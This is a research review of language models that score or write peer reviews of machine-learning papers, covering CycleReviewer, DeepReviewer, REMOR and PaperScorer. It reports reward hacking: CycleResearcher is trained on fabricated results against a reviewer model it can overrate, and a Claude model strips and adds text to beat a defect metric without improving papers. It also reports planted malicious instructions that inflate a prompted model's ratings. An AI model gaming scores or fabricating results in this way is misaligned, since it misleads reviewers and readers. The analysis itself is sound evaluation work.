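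### Evidence that CycleReviewer tells papers apart

Weng and colleagues addressed the concern that their model might simply give middling scores by comparing the distribution of its ratings with that of the human ratings. The two had similar peaks and a similar spread, so the model was not giving every paper the same score. This does not show that the high ratings went to the right papers, because assigning the human averages to papers at random would produce exactly the same distribution as the human ratings.

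Random assignment would, however, produce a large error. If reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.34, the human error in the table implies that the average of three reviewers' ratings has a variance of about 1.3. Guessing the mean for every paper would then give a squared error of 1.3 against those averages, and random assignment would give 2.6. CycleReviewer's squared error was 1.25. If its ratings had the same mean and spread as the human averages, the correlation between them would be about 1 − 1.25/2.6 ≈ 0.5. If its ratings were less spread out, the correlation could be as low as 0.24.

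The 74.2% accuracy on decisions also suggests that the model can tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Judging by its F1 score, GPT-4o gave almost every paper the same decision, and it was right 52.6% of the time. About half of the test papers must therefore have been accepted, so guessing would score about 50%.

Later tests of the smaller versions were much less favourable. *DeepReview* reports that the 8B and 70B models got 63–64% of ICLR 2024 decisions right, with rank correlations of 0.28 and 0.34. For ICLR 2025 papers, which were not in their training data, the correlations were 0.28 and 0.27. Model size probably explains little of the gap, since the 8B and 70B models performed similarly. The versions of the papers used might explain more of it. Konan and colleagues left ICLR 2024 out of their data because its accepted papers were available only as final published versions, which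 a model could use as a shortcut to predict acceptance.

### CycleReviewer as a reward

Weng and colleagues use CycleReviewer's ratings to train its companion model, CycleResearcher. CycleResearcher writes three papers from a list of references with abstracts. CycleReviewer rates them, and training then makes the highest-rated paper more probable and the lowest-rated one less probable. To save time, Weng and colleagues had CycleResearcher invent its experimental results.

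Papers by the 12-billion-parameter CycleResearcher scored 5.36 on average, up from 5.12 without this training. CycleReviewer gave human-written preprints an average of 5.24 and accepted conference papers 5.69. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 papers and kept the one CycleReviewer rated highest, the average score rose to 7.02, well above that of the accepted papers. Every result in the generated papers was fictitious, which a reviewer that reads only the text cannot directly detect.

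Three human experts in language processing rated ten of the selected papers at 4.8 on average, below the 5.36 that CycleReviewer gave to unselected ones. They rated ten papers by The AI Scientist lower still, at 3.6 on average. The sample is small, but this gap between the experts and CycleReviewer would be expected if selection partly favoured papers that CycleReviewer overrates. Weng and colleagues acknowledge this risk, known as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in the scoring rule. They suggest updating both models together, but that would help only if the reviewer also received new evidence about which papers are sound.

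In *Science or Slop?*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the released 8B CycleReviewer on AI-written papers from other sources. They matched 390 of these with accepted human-written papers, mostly on the same or a closely related problem. CycleReviewer rated the human paper higher in 68.5% of pairs, counting ties as half. Simply counting the sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to was enough to identify the AI paper in 90.5% of pairs.

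These figures alone do not make CycleReviewer a poor judge, because an AI-written paper need not be worse than its human counterpart. But Oh and colleagues also found that the ratings from this small model, though it was trained to reproduce human ones, were less closely related to ICLR reviewers' ratings than their own "slop" score was. The slop score involves no training on reviews. It combines six structural signs of disconnected reasoning, such as repeated sentences and unexplained citations. Of the systems they compared, only the slop score was significantly related to all four review scores: overall rating, soundness, presentation and contribution.

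### DeepReviewer's written reasoning

A published review contains a reviewer's conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them, so a model that copies reviews learns only the conclusions. To fill this gap in DeepReviewer's training data, *DeepReview* adds reasoning written by other language models. Its dataset, DeepReview-13K, has 4,131 papers from ICLR 2024 and 9,247 from ICLR 2025, each with reasoning in three stages.

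In the novelty stage, Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose model, first writes three research questions about the paper. A smaller Qwen model turns them into search terms, which retrieve about 60 related papers. Another program ranks these papers, and a model built for questions about scientific literature writes a report on the ten most relevant. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking separately analyses the paper's motivation, ideas, methods and experiments.

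In the review stage, Qwen rewrites each human review together with the authors' reply, turning criticisms into concrete suggestions. In the reliability stage, Gemini searches the paper for evidence to support each comment and assigns the comment a confidence level. Qwen then writes a new meta-review from the original one, the reviewers' comments and Gemini's checks.

The models that wrote this reasoning therefore had access to the human verdict, or something close to it, because reviews and meta-reviews usually make clear whether a paper succeeded, even without numerical ratings. Qwen finally checked every example and discarded those in which the reasoning contradicted the final evaluation, including its scores. The remaining examples are arguments for a known conclusion. They may be good arguments, but they don't record how anyone reached the rating.

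DeepReviewer has only the paper and its literature search when it assesses a new submission, so it must write the reviews, rebuttal and meta-review itself. Some suggestions in its training data draw on experiments or proofs that first appeared in the authors' replies. Unless the stored paper already included them, the model learns to produce details missing from its input, which could encourage it to make things up.

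### How much the reasoning contributes

DeepReviewer can run with or without its three stages, which makes it possible to measure their effect. Fast mode goes straight to the final assessment and uses about 3,000 tokens. Standard mode adds the reviews and the reliability check, and Best mode runs everything, including the literature search, in about 14,500 tokens. The rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.326 in Fast mode to 0.355 in Best mode, so nearly all of the agreement was present without the written reasoning. The gain is also uncertain, because with 652 test papers each correlation has a standard error of about 0.035. Testing both modes on the same papers makes the comparison somewhat more precise than that figure suggests.

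*DeepReview* also credits the reasoning with making the model hard to manipulate. When the developers inserted malicious instructions into papers, DeepReviewer's average rating rose only from 5.38 to 5.69, while a prompted Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's rose from 4.23 to 8.49. But DeepReviewer was compared only with prompted models. A fine-tuned reviewer without the reasoning might resist just as well, because fine-tuning on human ratings already pulls its scores towards the usual range.

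The developers had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking compare the written reviews in pairs. On ICLR 2024 papers, it rated DeepReviewer's reviews better overall than those of a prompted GPT-o1 in 88% of cases, and better than CycleReviewer-70B's in 98%. *DeepReview* argues that the judge was objective because it preferred DeepReviewer's reviews to Gemini's own, by 59% to 26%. But DeepReviewer was trained on text that Gemini helped to write, so a bias towards Gemini's style could favour both sides. On technical accuracy, where style should matter least, DeepReviewer won 19% of the comparisons with Gemini, lost 21% and tied the rest.

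### DeepReviewer's ratings and the independent retest

The main results come from 652 ICLR 2024 papers and 634 ICLR 2025 papers held out from training. The last row of this table is calculated from the share of accepted papers in each set.

| Model | Squared error, 2024 / 2025 | Rank correlation, 2024 / 2025 | Correct decisions, 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 4.16 / 4.77 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 52.5% / 42.6% |
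| CycleReviewer-70B | 2.49 / 2.43 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 63.0% / 67.8% |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 64.1% / 68.8% |
| Reject every paper | – | – | 56.3% / 68.9% |

*DeepReview* highlights that its model's squared error is 44.8% lower than CycleReviewer-70B's on ICLR 2025 papers. The reduction for 2024 is 47.2%. A model could achieve most of this gain without judging the papers. If average ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, as they may have had in the OpenReviewer test, guessing the mean rating for every paper would give a squared error of 1.44, which is 41% below CycleReviewer-70B's in 2025.

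The rank correlations are better evidence, and they show a smaller advantage. On the 2024 papers, DeepReviewer ranked barely better than CycleReviewer-70B or the prompted DeepSeek-R1, whose squared error was three times DeepReviewer's. Its lead was clearer on the 2025 papers, but its correlation of 0.40 was still below the 0.445 that Huang and Zhou found between one human reviewer and the average of the others at the same conference.

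DeepReviewer's 64.1% accuracy on ICLR 2024 decisions is well above the 56.3% that rejecting every paper would achieve. On ICLR 2025, where a smaller share of the test papers was accepted, it did no better than rejecting every paper. Its accuracy and F1 scores imply a balanced accuracy of about 63% for 2024 and 62% for 2025, so its higher raw accuracy in 2025 comes from the larger share of rejected papers.

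In October 2026, Konan and colleagues retested two sizes of DeepReviewer on ICLR 2025 and 2026 papers, half of them accepted. They ran the models in Standard mode with four simulated reviewers. For all the existing models, they used a small separate sample to adjust the acceptance threshold where this improved accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
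| DeepReviewer-7B | 59.7% | 0.618 | 0.22 |
| DeepReviewer-14B | 64.9% | 0.667 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 62.8% | 0.673 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 64.4% | 0.681 | 0.37 |

The 14B model's results were consistent with the original ones. Its rank correlation fell between the two original values, and its accuracy was slightly above the balanced accuracy implied by the original test. It also performed about as well as two much newer prompted models that read the same text.

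DeepReviewer may have been trained on reviews of many of the 2025 papers in the retest. Konan and colleagues describe its training data as running up to ICLR 2024, but DeepReview-13K includes 9,247 papers from ICLR 2025, equal to about four fifths of the submissions that Kargaran and colleagues collected for that year. DeepReviewer was less accurate on the 2026 papers, which it could not have trained on. The prompted models and those that Konan and colleagues trained also did worse on them, so the drop is not clear evidence of memorisation.

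### What REMOR and ReviewRL reward

CycleReviewer and DeepReviewer learn by copying examples. Reinforcement learning could in principle produce a better reviewer than the humans who wrote the training reviews, if better reviews received higher rewards.

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, started with a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 16,800 reviews from ICLR 2017 to 2020, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add reasoning to the reviews. They scored every human review with their reward function and used only the top tenth, about 1,700, for fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning.

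The reward has nine parts. Eight measure the share of a review's sentences that a classifier labels as a particular type: criticism, praise, examples, suggestions, or remarks on importance, methods, results or presentation. The ninth is METEOR, a machine translation metric used here to measure how much the review's wording overlaps with the paper's.

Neither the verdict nor the truth of a criticism affects this reward. A sentence such as "The results need a comparison with a simpler method, for example linear regression" can earn the same credit for criticism, an example and a suggestion even if the paper already contains that comparison. Rewarding overlap with the paper's wording discourages reviews that could apply to any paper, but it also encourages repeating the paper.

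Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one model, REMOR-U, with equal weights on all nine parts of the reward. For another, REMOR-H, they derived the weights from people's choices between pairs of reviews. A standard analysis of those choices gave some parts negative weights, which the researchers considered implausible, so they required all weights to be positive. METEOR, which measures word overlap with the paper, then received 8.67 of the 9 available points, or 96% of the weight in the "human-aligned" reward. Taechoyotin and Acuna found that REMOR-U gave more substantive feedback than REMOR-H.

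Both models reportedly earn more than twice the average reward of human reviews. The models were trained to maximise this reward, so the result shows that the training worked, but not that the reviews are twice as good or even correct.

Oh and colleagues show how such scores can improve without the text getting better. They gave a Claude model a list of the structural defects that their slop score counts and asked it to revise AI-written papers. When told that a sentence repeated an earlier one, the model removed the sentence along with four citations. It added references to three sections, three tables and two figures throughout a conclusion after being told that no other section mentioned a certain table. The revised papers had fewer defects than human papers on three of the six measures, although most of the new references did not connect evidence to a claim.

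ReviewRL goes further than REMOR by including the rating in its reward. Wu and colleagues describe it as combining retrieved literature with a rule-based reward for both the quality of the review and the consistency of its rating. However, if the reward is based on closeness to human ratings, a model can earn much of it by giving ratings near the average, as the constant guess does.

Rewarding correct decisions on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers removes that option, but the results have been poor. The PaperScorer models that Konan and colleagues trained this way reached 55–56% accuracy on ICLR papers.

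## PaperScorer: what a model trained only on accept and reject decisions learns

Konan and colleagues at Princeton University trained their main PaperScorer models by fine-tuning them directly on the conference's decisions, without reviews or ratings. The best of these models got 68.3% of decisions right on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, where the ceiling on accuracy is somewhere in the high seventies. They also tried reinforcement learning as a side experiment.

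A model trained only on accept and reject decisions has no reviewers' phrases to copy. It also can't improve its score on a balanced test by giving middling answers, which explain much of the low rating error of OpenReviewer and CycleReviewer. But it can use anything in the file that correlates with acceptance, so the result depends on how clean the data are.

### Whole papers in, one word out

Konan and colleagues collected 45,328 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2026. They excluded 2024 and sampled the rejected papers so that each year had about as many rejections as acceptances, which left 24,888 papers, two thirds of them from 2025 and 2026. A program removed authors' names, affiliations, acknowledgements, links to code, and everything from the reference list onward.

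One model reads the extracted text, which includes formulas and tables but no figures, and another reads a screenshot of every page. Both have 7 billion parameters and are based on Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 probably predates the public release of ICLR's 2025 decisions, so memory of the test decisions is unlikely to explain the results. When the researchers switched the text model to Qwen3, whose original training data could include the 2025 decisions, accuracy was 65%, compared with 66% for the Qwen2.5 version.

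After fine-tuning, nearly all of the model's probability falls on the words "Accept" and "Reject". The acceptance score, p(accept), is the share that falls on "Accept", and it can also be expressed as log-odds:

ℓ = log P("Accept") − log P("Reject") = log(p(accept) / (1 − p(accept)))

The model accepts a paper when ℓ is above zero, or p(accept) above one half.

A text model trained on the natural mix of papers, most of which were rejected, recognised accepted papers less often than rejected ones, by 34.5 percentage points. Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers cut the gap to 6.6 points.

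The table gives results for ICLR 2025 and 2026 papers, with the prompted models' acceptance thresholds adjusted as in the DeepReviewer retest.

| Model | Input | Accuracy | AUC | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer | Page images | 68.3% | 0.736 | 0.48 |
| PaperScorer | Text | 66.0% | 0.721 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Page images | 65.6% | 0.672 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Page images | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.38 |
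| GPT-5.5, prompted | Page images | 63.4% | 0.692 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent, prompted | Text and images | 61.2% | 0.711 | 0.44 |
| PaperScorer, reinforcement learning | Text | 56.1% | 0.517 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | Text | 49.9% | 0.496 | 0.00 |

PaperScorer's lead over the best prompted model is only 2.7 points and may be due to chance. Konan and colleagues report significance tests against the two larger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. On the papers that both models judged, PaperScorer leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 7.3. An interval that wide around 2.7 would include zero. The evidence that PaperScorer ranks papers better is stronger. Its AUC is 0.066 higher than GPT-5.5's, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.098. Still, the Claude agent, which was not trained on decisions, ranked papers almost as well as the text version of PaperScorer.

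PaperScorer's scores also correlate with reviewers' ratings, which it never saw in training. The correlation is 0.48, compared with 0.38 for DeepReviewer-14B on the same test, and is slightly higher than the 0.445 that Huang and Zhou found for a single human reviewer at ICLR 2025. However, the human comparison favours the model because its scores are compared with the average rating of all the reviewers, and because the test set has a larger share of accepted papers than the conference, which spreads the ratings out and makes papers easier to rank.

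Model size made little difference. Versions with 3 billion and 14 billion parameters mostly scored within two points of the 7-billion-parameter version, and few of the differences were statistically significant.

### Clues in earlier datasets

Konan and colleagues also checked earlier datasets for shortcuts by counting how often each clue to the decision appeared in accepted and in rejected papers. The last column of the table, calculated for this report from their counts, gives the balanced accuracy of a program that accepts every paper with the clue and rejects the rest.

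| Clue | Dataset | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Balanced accuracy of the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX source | DeepReview, 2024 | 78.7% | 41.2% | 69% |
| LaTeX source | DeepReview, 2025 | 53.0% | 37.8% | 58% |
| Authors' names | AI Scientist, 2022 | 100% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| Acknowledgements heading | AI Scientist, 2022 | 74.5% | 2.8% | 86% |
| Authors' names | ICLR 2024, uncleaned | 99.7% | 0.4% | 99.7% |
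| Link to code in abstract | ICLR 2024, uncleaned | 22.5% | 1.1% | 61% |
| Acknowledgements heading | PaperScorer | 0.9% | 1.7% | 50% |

Authors' names show which papers in the AI Scientist data are final published versions. A less obvious clue in the DeepReview data is that some papers contain LaTeX commands, such as the one that begins an equation, while others are plain text from a PDF. Accepted papers contain the commands almost twice as often as rejected ones, perhaps because their authors more often post the source files on a preprint server. A program that checked only for these commands would do as well on the 2024 papers as PaperScorer does on clean data.

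DeepReviewer may not have used the LaTeX clue in its dataset. Its balanced accuracy on its own 2024 test papers was about 63%, below what the clue alone would give, and its accuracy was 64.9% when Konan and colleagues retested it on clean data. The clue may matter more for CycleReviewer, whose largest version got 74.2% of decisions right. CycleReviewer's dataset also mixes LaTeX source with converted PDFs of ICLR 2024 papers, but Konan and colleagues did not audit it.

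The ICLR 2024 data was hard to clean. For accepted papers, only the final versions, which name the authors, are public, so Konan and colleagues deleted the names from the text and whitened them out of the page images. The image model was still suspiciously accurate. The author block and code link had pushed the rest of the first page down, so the introduction started at a different height in accepted papers even after the names were removed. The cleaning mostly worked for the text, but they dropped the whole year.

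For the other years they used the last version from the rebuttal period, including any revisions, for both accepted and rejected papers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Re²*, avoided the revisions by taking the latest version in each paper's revision history from before the conference's submission deadline. Their dataset has 19,926 initial submissions with 70,668 reviews, from 24 conferences and 21 workshops. They report that in most earlier review datasets there is no guarantee that the papers are initial versions.

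Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on this data, and it got 63.2% of decisions right on a test set where accepting every paper would get 60.2%. Its precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 63–65%, a little below that of PaperScorer's text model. The two studies differ in venues, training and amount of data, so the gap does not show how much the revisions help. Measuring that would require training the same model on both versions of the same papers.

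Signs of revision could help a model predict acceptance, even though they have little to do with quality. Authors often mark their changes in coloured text, which appears in some of PaperScorer's page images. ICLR also allowed longer papers during the rebuttal than at submission in every year of the data except 2020. Authors with encouraging reviews have more reason to revise, so coloured passages and extra length could partly indicate how the reviews went. Konan and colleagues filter papers by length for each year, but that would not remove the effect. Using initial submissions would, but according to their audit, ICLR has not made these public since 2023.

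The image model reaches 77.5% accuracy on a second PaperScorer dataset of 83,656 arXiv papers. This dataset's labels are weaker because a paper counts as rejected if it uses a conference's template but never appears in that conference's proceedings, and some of these papers may never have been submitted. Accepted papers are often versions uploaded after review. Part of the higher accuracy may therefore come from telling finished papers from unfinished ones.

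### What length and word counts achieve

Before training the large models, Konan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model that estimates a probability from a weighted sum of features. The features were simple counts, such as the number of words, figure references and topic terms. It predicted 61.1% of ICLR decisions correctly, about 11 percentage points better than guessing, compared with 16 points for PaperScorer's text model.

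Paper length was the strongest predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.47. Increasing the logarithm of the word count by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^0.47, or 1.6, if the other features stay the same. More sentences in the abstract (0.23), a more varied vocabulary (0.21) and more references to figures (0.18) also went with acceptance. Long sentences (−0.18) and a wordy abstract (−0.14) went with rejection. The number of times a paper used the word "novel" made almost no difference (0.01).

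These features may be relevant to merit. A longer paper may contain more experiments, and one with many figure references may present more evidence. But a regression on such counts cannot check whether the experiments support the claims.

Adding word frequencies to the regression closes most of the remaining gap with PaperScorer. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, Yang and Wang (2026) trained a logistic regression on the same ICLR decisions, using the frequencies of single words and two-word phrases in the first 30,000 characters, plus counts of figures, tables, equations and the like. On the 1,667 ICLR test papers, its AUC was 0.642 without the word and phrase frequencies and 0.700 with them. The released 3-billion-parameter text version of PaperScorer scored 0.720 on the same papers, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter version.

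The regression and the 3-billion-parameter model also ranked the papers similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The regression ignores almost all word order, so it cannot follow an argument, yet it comes close to the fine-tuned language model in both accuracy and ranking. PaperScorer may work differently, since two models can reach similar rankings from different evidence. But its accuracy on text is weak evidence that it follows a paper's reasoning.

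Konan and colleagues also added their simple counts to PaperScorer's input. The text model gained less than a point and the image model got slightly worse, which suggests that the models already extract most of this information from the paper.

### Training with and without written reasoning

The largest difference between the PaperScorer models comes from the training method. With the same Qwen2.5 text model and the same papers, training directly on the decision gave 66.0% accuracy, while reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, gave 56.1%. For page images, the accuracies were 68.3% and 55.0%.

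Konan and colleagues suggest that a single, noisy accept or reject label is too little feedback to teach long reasoning. Too little variation in the model's answers was probably an obstacle too. Their method has the model write eight answers for each paper and rewards those that do better than the others in the group. If all eight give the same verdict in the right format, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that paper. The untrained text model answered "Accept" 99.3% of the time, so all eight answers would agree for at least 0.993⁸ ≈ 94% of papers at the start of training (this report's calculation).

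The outcome fits this explanation. After training, the text model still accepted 93% of papers, and its AUC of 0.517 was barely above chance. Because this form of reinforcement learning failed to get started, the experiment is poor evidence about the value of reasoning. The prompted models also wrote out reasoning, typically 1,500 to 2,300 tokens per ICLR paper, and scored far higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

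Another experiment added about 1,000 "thinking tokens" before the decision during direct training, but accuracy did not improve. The tokens had no content, so they gave the model more computation before its answer but no intermediate conclusions to build on.

Reviews written by other models did not reliably help either. When the researchers appended reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash to the papers, the image model lost 3.8 points on 2025 papers and 2.0 on 2026 papers. The text model lost 1.1 points on 2025 papers and gained 0.7 on 2026 papers.

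Konan and colleagues then reversed the procedure by giving PaperScorer's verdict to a Claude agent before it wrote its review. On 500 ICLR papers, 30% of them accepted, the agent's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. They present this as a gain over either model alone, since PaperScorer scored 69.6%, but rejecting every paper would have scored 70%. The agent switched its decision on 21.6% of the papers, but the average similarity of its reviews to the human ones, as graded by GPT-5.5, rose only from 4.28 to 4.33 out of 5.

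### Reversed papers and shrunken pages

Two further experiments altered the papers themselves. In the first, Konan and colleagues reversed the order of the pages or, for text, of the sections, then trained and tested new models on the reordered papers. On test papers from all years, accuracy fell from 68.4% to 67.2% for images and from 67.0% to 65.7% for text. The models evidently do not depend on the argument running from introduction to conclusion. But each page or section was still intact, and a human expert could also judge a paper after reading its sections out of order.

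In the second, they shrank ten pages into one image of 2,380 by 1,512 pixels, which left each page with about a third of its original resolution. A model trained on these images reached 66.1%, down 2.2 points, and its AUC fell from 0.736 to 0.704. To measure how much text was still legible, the researchers asked the untrained image model to transcribe the pages. It recovered about 80% of the text from normal screenshots and about 30% from the shrunken ones.

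The result revives an idea from *Deep Paper Gestalt* (2018), in which Jia-Bin Huang trained an image classifier to predict acceptance from a paper's overall look. Synced's *Can AI Judge a Paper on Appearance Alone* (2018) reported that many researchers welcomed the attempt to relieve overworked reviewers, but many also doubted that it would work in practice. One of them, David Madras, objected that acceptance should depend on content and not just appearance. Huang's classifier could also succeed by recognising the format, because the rejected class consisted of workshop papers, which are shorter and have different page headers.

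PaperScorer's data do not have that flaw. Konan and colleagues conjecture that their image model relies partly on appearance, but they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of appearance from that of the text that remains readable. That text is nearly a third of the paper, which may be enough to predict decisions well, since word frequencies alone do so. The image model's 2.3-point advantage over the text model is also ambiguous, because the images include figures, which show results as well as affect a paper's appearance.

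These results are what one would expect from a model that recognises the general pattern of an accepted paper. Accuracy in the high sixties does not require written reasoning, a particular page order or fully legible text. The experiments do not establish whether the model judges some of the science internally, or whether better-trained reasoning could predict the decisions that pattern recognition misses.

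### Where the predictions are right

PaperScorer's image model does well on the papers that reviewers rated lowest and highest but is near chance on those in the middle, with its worst results just below the median. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also near chance in the middle. They identify the lowest-rated papers reliably but do poorly on the highest-rated ones.

Some of that last difference may come from the threshold rather than judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 34% of the papers when given page images, so it had to reject many good ones. The failure in the middle may reflect the accuracy ceiling, which is lowest for papers that committees would decide almost at random. Area chairs also decide such cases after reading reviews and discussions that the models do not have.

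The model's confidence is a useful guide to which predictions to trust. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that predictions made with 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time. PaperScorer's image model was slightly overconfident. Konan and colleagues corrected this with one number, the temperature τ, and added a term for the conference's acceptance rate π:

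p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = ℓ/τ + log(π/(1 − π))

For the image model on ICLR, τ is 1.25 and π is 0.31. A paper with an original score of 0.60 has ℓ = 0.41, so z = −0.48 and the corrected probability is 38%. For an original score of 0.90, the corrected probability is 72%. On the balanced test the rate term disappears, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 4.9 to 3.1 percentage points. About a third of the ICLR papers get a confidence of 70% or more, and the model is right on nearly 80% of those.

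The results are less impressive at the conference's real acceptance rate. The model is right 47% of the time when it predicts acceptance and 82% of the time when it predicts rejection. There are so many rejected papers that the third it wrongly accepts outnumber the accepted papers it identifies correctly. Its overall accuracy is 65.6%, lower than the 69% it would get by rejecting every paper, though a stricter threshold for acceptance would improve its accuracy.

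Good calibration does not show what a model's confidence is based on. A regression on paper length could be equally well calibrated, though it would make high-confidence predictions less often.

The score also correlates with later citations. Across 678 ICLR 2025 papers, the correlation was about 0.25, compared with 0.26 for the human ratings. However, acceptance itself makes a paper more visible, so a score that predicts acceptance should predict citations to some extent even if it measures nothing else.

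### Attention maps and edited papers

Konan and colleagues tried to find out which parts of a paper drive the prediction, first by looking at *attention*, the weights with which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. When the model made its final decision, 37% of the attention in its last layer went to the discussion and conclusion, 28% to the experiments, 15% to the methods, 9% to the introduction and 7% to the background.

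This could mean that the model relies on results and their interpretation, or that attention favours text close to the decision whatever it contains, since those sections come last. Last-layer attention also misses information that earlier layers have already moved between parts of the paper. The researchers therefore treat the maps as descriptive, and the maps cover only a few papers.

They next tested whether editing a paper changed its score. They chose 30 accepted papers from ICLR 2026 that reviewers had marked down for presentation and that the text model scored just below the threshold, between 0.45 and 0.50. A GPT-5.5 agent rewrote one section at a time without changing any numerical results, and saved up to four versions. This produced about 600 versions. Edits to the experiments and discussion raised the acceptance score most, by 5.4–6.1%, followed by the methods at 4.7% and the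 introduction and background at 3.9–4.2%.

The order roughly matches the attention map, but the comparison between sections uses the largest change among the four versions. The largest of four random changes is usually positive, so some increase would appear even if the edits had no effect on average. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the agent saw PaperScorer's score after each version. If it did, it could have been tuning the text to PaperScorer.

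The effect of an edit also depended on its type. Restructuring the narrative helped in the discussion but hurt in the introduction, and adding evidence from tables and figures to the discussion hurt most. Konan and colleagues conclude that the model has learned how a paper should be organised. However, the tests covered five sections and five types of edit, with only about 24 versions per combination. They also acknowledge the limits of these tests: "We cannot yet say why the model favors one paper over another."

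Yang and Wang ran a larger and more controlled test on two released text models with 3 billion parameters each, one trained on the ICLR data and the other on the arXiv data. They excluded 131 of the 991 ICLR 2026 test papers because these resembled papers in the training data, as a resubmitted paper would. A language model rewrote single paragraphs to read more convincingly, and a second model rejected any rewrite that changed the facts or the strength of a claim. This left 3,321 rewrites of paragraphs from 198 papers for the main comparison.

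The rewrites changed the scores by only 1.0 to 1.4 points out of 100 on average, and adding a single space changed them about half as much. The two PaperScorer models ranked the original papers fairly similarly (a correlation of 0.60) but barely agreed on which rewrites improved a paper (0.05), so they give authors almost no consistent guidance on wording. They agreed somewhat more on which paragraphs lowered the score most when scrambled (0.23).

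Yang and Wang also tested whether the models respond to missing evidence. In 93 papers, they deleted the paragraphs reporting one experimental result that supported a claim in the abstract or introduction. For comparison, they deleted a similar amount of background text from the same papers. Neither model's scores differed detectably between the two deletions.

A reviewer who judged papers on their evidence should usually penalise a missing result more than missing background material. But the test could have missed an effect as large as that of an average rewrite, so it does not show that the models ignore evidence, and Yang and Wang do not claim that it does. Losing background material can also be a legitimate reason for a lower score, and in a check of 20 deleted results, six deletions had left the text incoherent.

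## Transfer to other years, venues and disciplines

Most results so far come from testing a model on the conferences that supplied its training data. A journal in another field, or the same conference a few years later, may judge papers by different criteria, and a model that has learned one conference's criteria would then be less accurate.

### Whose papers and reviews are in the data

ICLR supplies most of the rejected papers because it releases all of them. Konan and colleagues found that two other machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS from 2021 to 2025 and ICML in 2025, released a rejected paper on OpenReview only if its authors opted in. ICML in 2023 and 2024 and COLM, a conference on language models, released none.

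Dataset builders have had to work around this. PeerRead, from 2018, was one of the first collections of peer reviews. According to Hatzel and colleagues, its makers took reviews of accepted papers from reviewing platforms and, for the rejected class, used preprints that a conference had probably turned down. In *NLPEER*, Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) gathered only reviews with an open licence or the consent of the people involved. The four computational-linguistics parts of their dataset contain 723 papers, but only about 60 are rejections, nearly all from two small collections taken from PeerRead.

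| Dataset | Years | Papers | Field | Rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeerRead, parts with consent | 2015–17 | 158 | Computational linguistics | about 35% |
| NLPeer, newly donated parts | 2020–22 | 565 | Computational linguistics | about 1% |
| NLPeer, F1000Research part | 2012–22 | 4,949 | Many, including medicine | no final decisions |
| OpenReviewer | from 2022 | 36,000 | Machine learning | mainly from ICLR |
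| DeepReview-13K | 2024–25 | 13,378 | Machine learning | 56–69% of test papers |
| PaperScorer, ICLR | 2020–26, without 2024 | 24,888 | Machine learning | 50% |
| PaperScorer, arXiv | 2020–26 | 83,656 | Machine learning | 50%, inferred |

A shortage of rejected papers distorts tests as well as training. Hatzel and colleagues scored five prompted models separately on accepted and rejected papers from the ACL's review system. With its best prompt, Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had the highest correlation with human ratings on accepted papers (0.37) and the lowest on rejected ones (0.03). A benchmark of accepted papers alone would have ranked it first. The accepted papers also averaged 2.0 reviews each, compared with 1.1 for the rejected ones. Because the correlation uses the human rating closest to the model's, the extra reviews make agreement on accepted papers look better.

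The only large part of NLPeer from outside computer science comes from F1000Research, which publishes papers before reviewing them openly. Its reviewers choose between approving a paper, approving it with reservations and rejecting it, so their verdicts are not equivalent to conference ratings. All of NLPeer is in English, and Dycke and colleagues note that it under-represents the arts and humanities. The 2025 survey *Transforming Science with Large Language Models* likewise finds that research on peer review has covered a limited range of scientific fields.

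Small fields may also have too few reviews to train on. Dycke and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to predict a reviewer's score from the text of the review and the paper's abstract, an easier task than judging the paper. On F1000Research, the models' typical error was 0.21, against 0.41 for always predicting the mean score. The models also beat this baseline on the 476 papers from ACL Rolling Review, but on the three smaller collections they did about as well or worse. With only 30% of the Rolling Review training data, they lost nearly all of their advantage over the baseline.

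### PaperScorer away from its training source

Konan and colleagues trained PaperScorer models separately on ICLR papers and on their arXiv collection, which covers NeurIPS, CVPR, AAAI and other machine-learning venues. They then tested each model on the other source. The table compares the versions that read page images with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a prompted model.

| Model | Tested on | Accepted papers found | Rejected papers found | Accuracy | AUC |
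|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ICLR | ICLR | 69% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.736 |
| Trained on ICLR | arXiv | 50% | 78% | 64.2% | 0.719 |
| Trained on arXiv | arXiv | 75% | 80% | 77.5% | 0.843 |
| Trained on arXiv | ICLR | 52.5% | 69% | 60.7% | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | ICLR | 49% | 81% | 65.1% | 0.690 |
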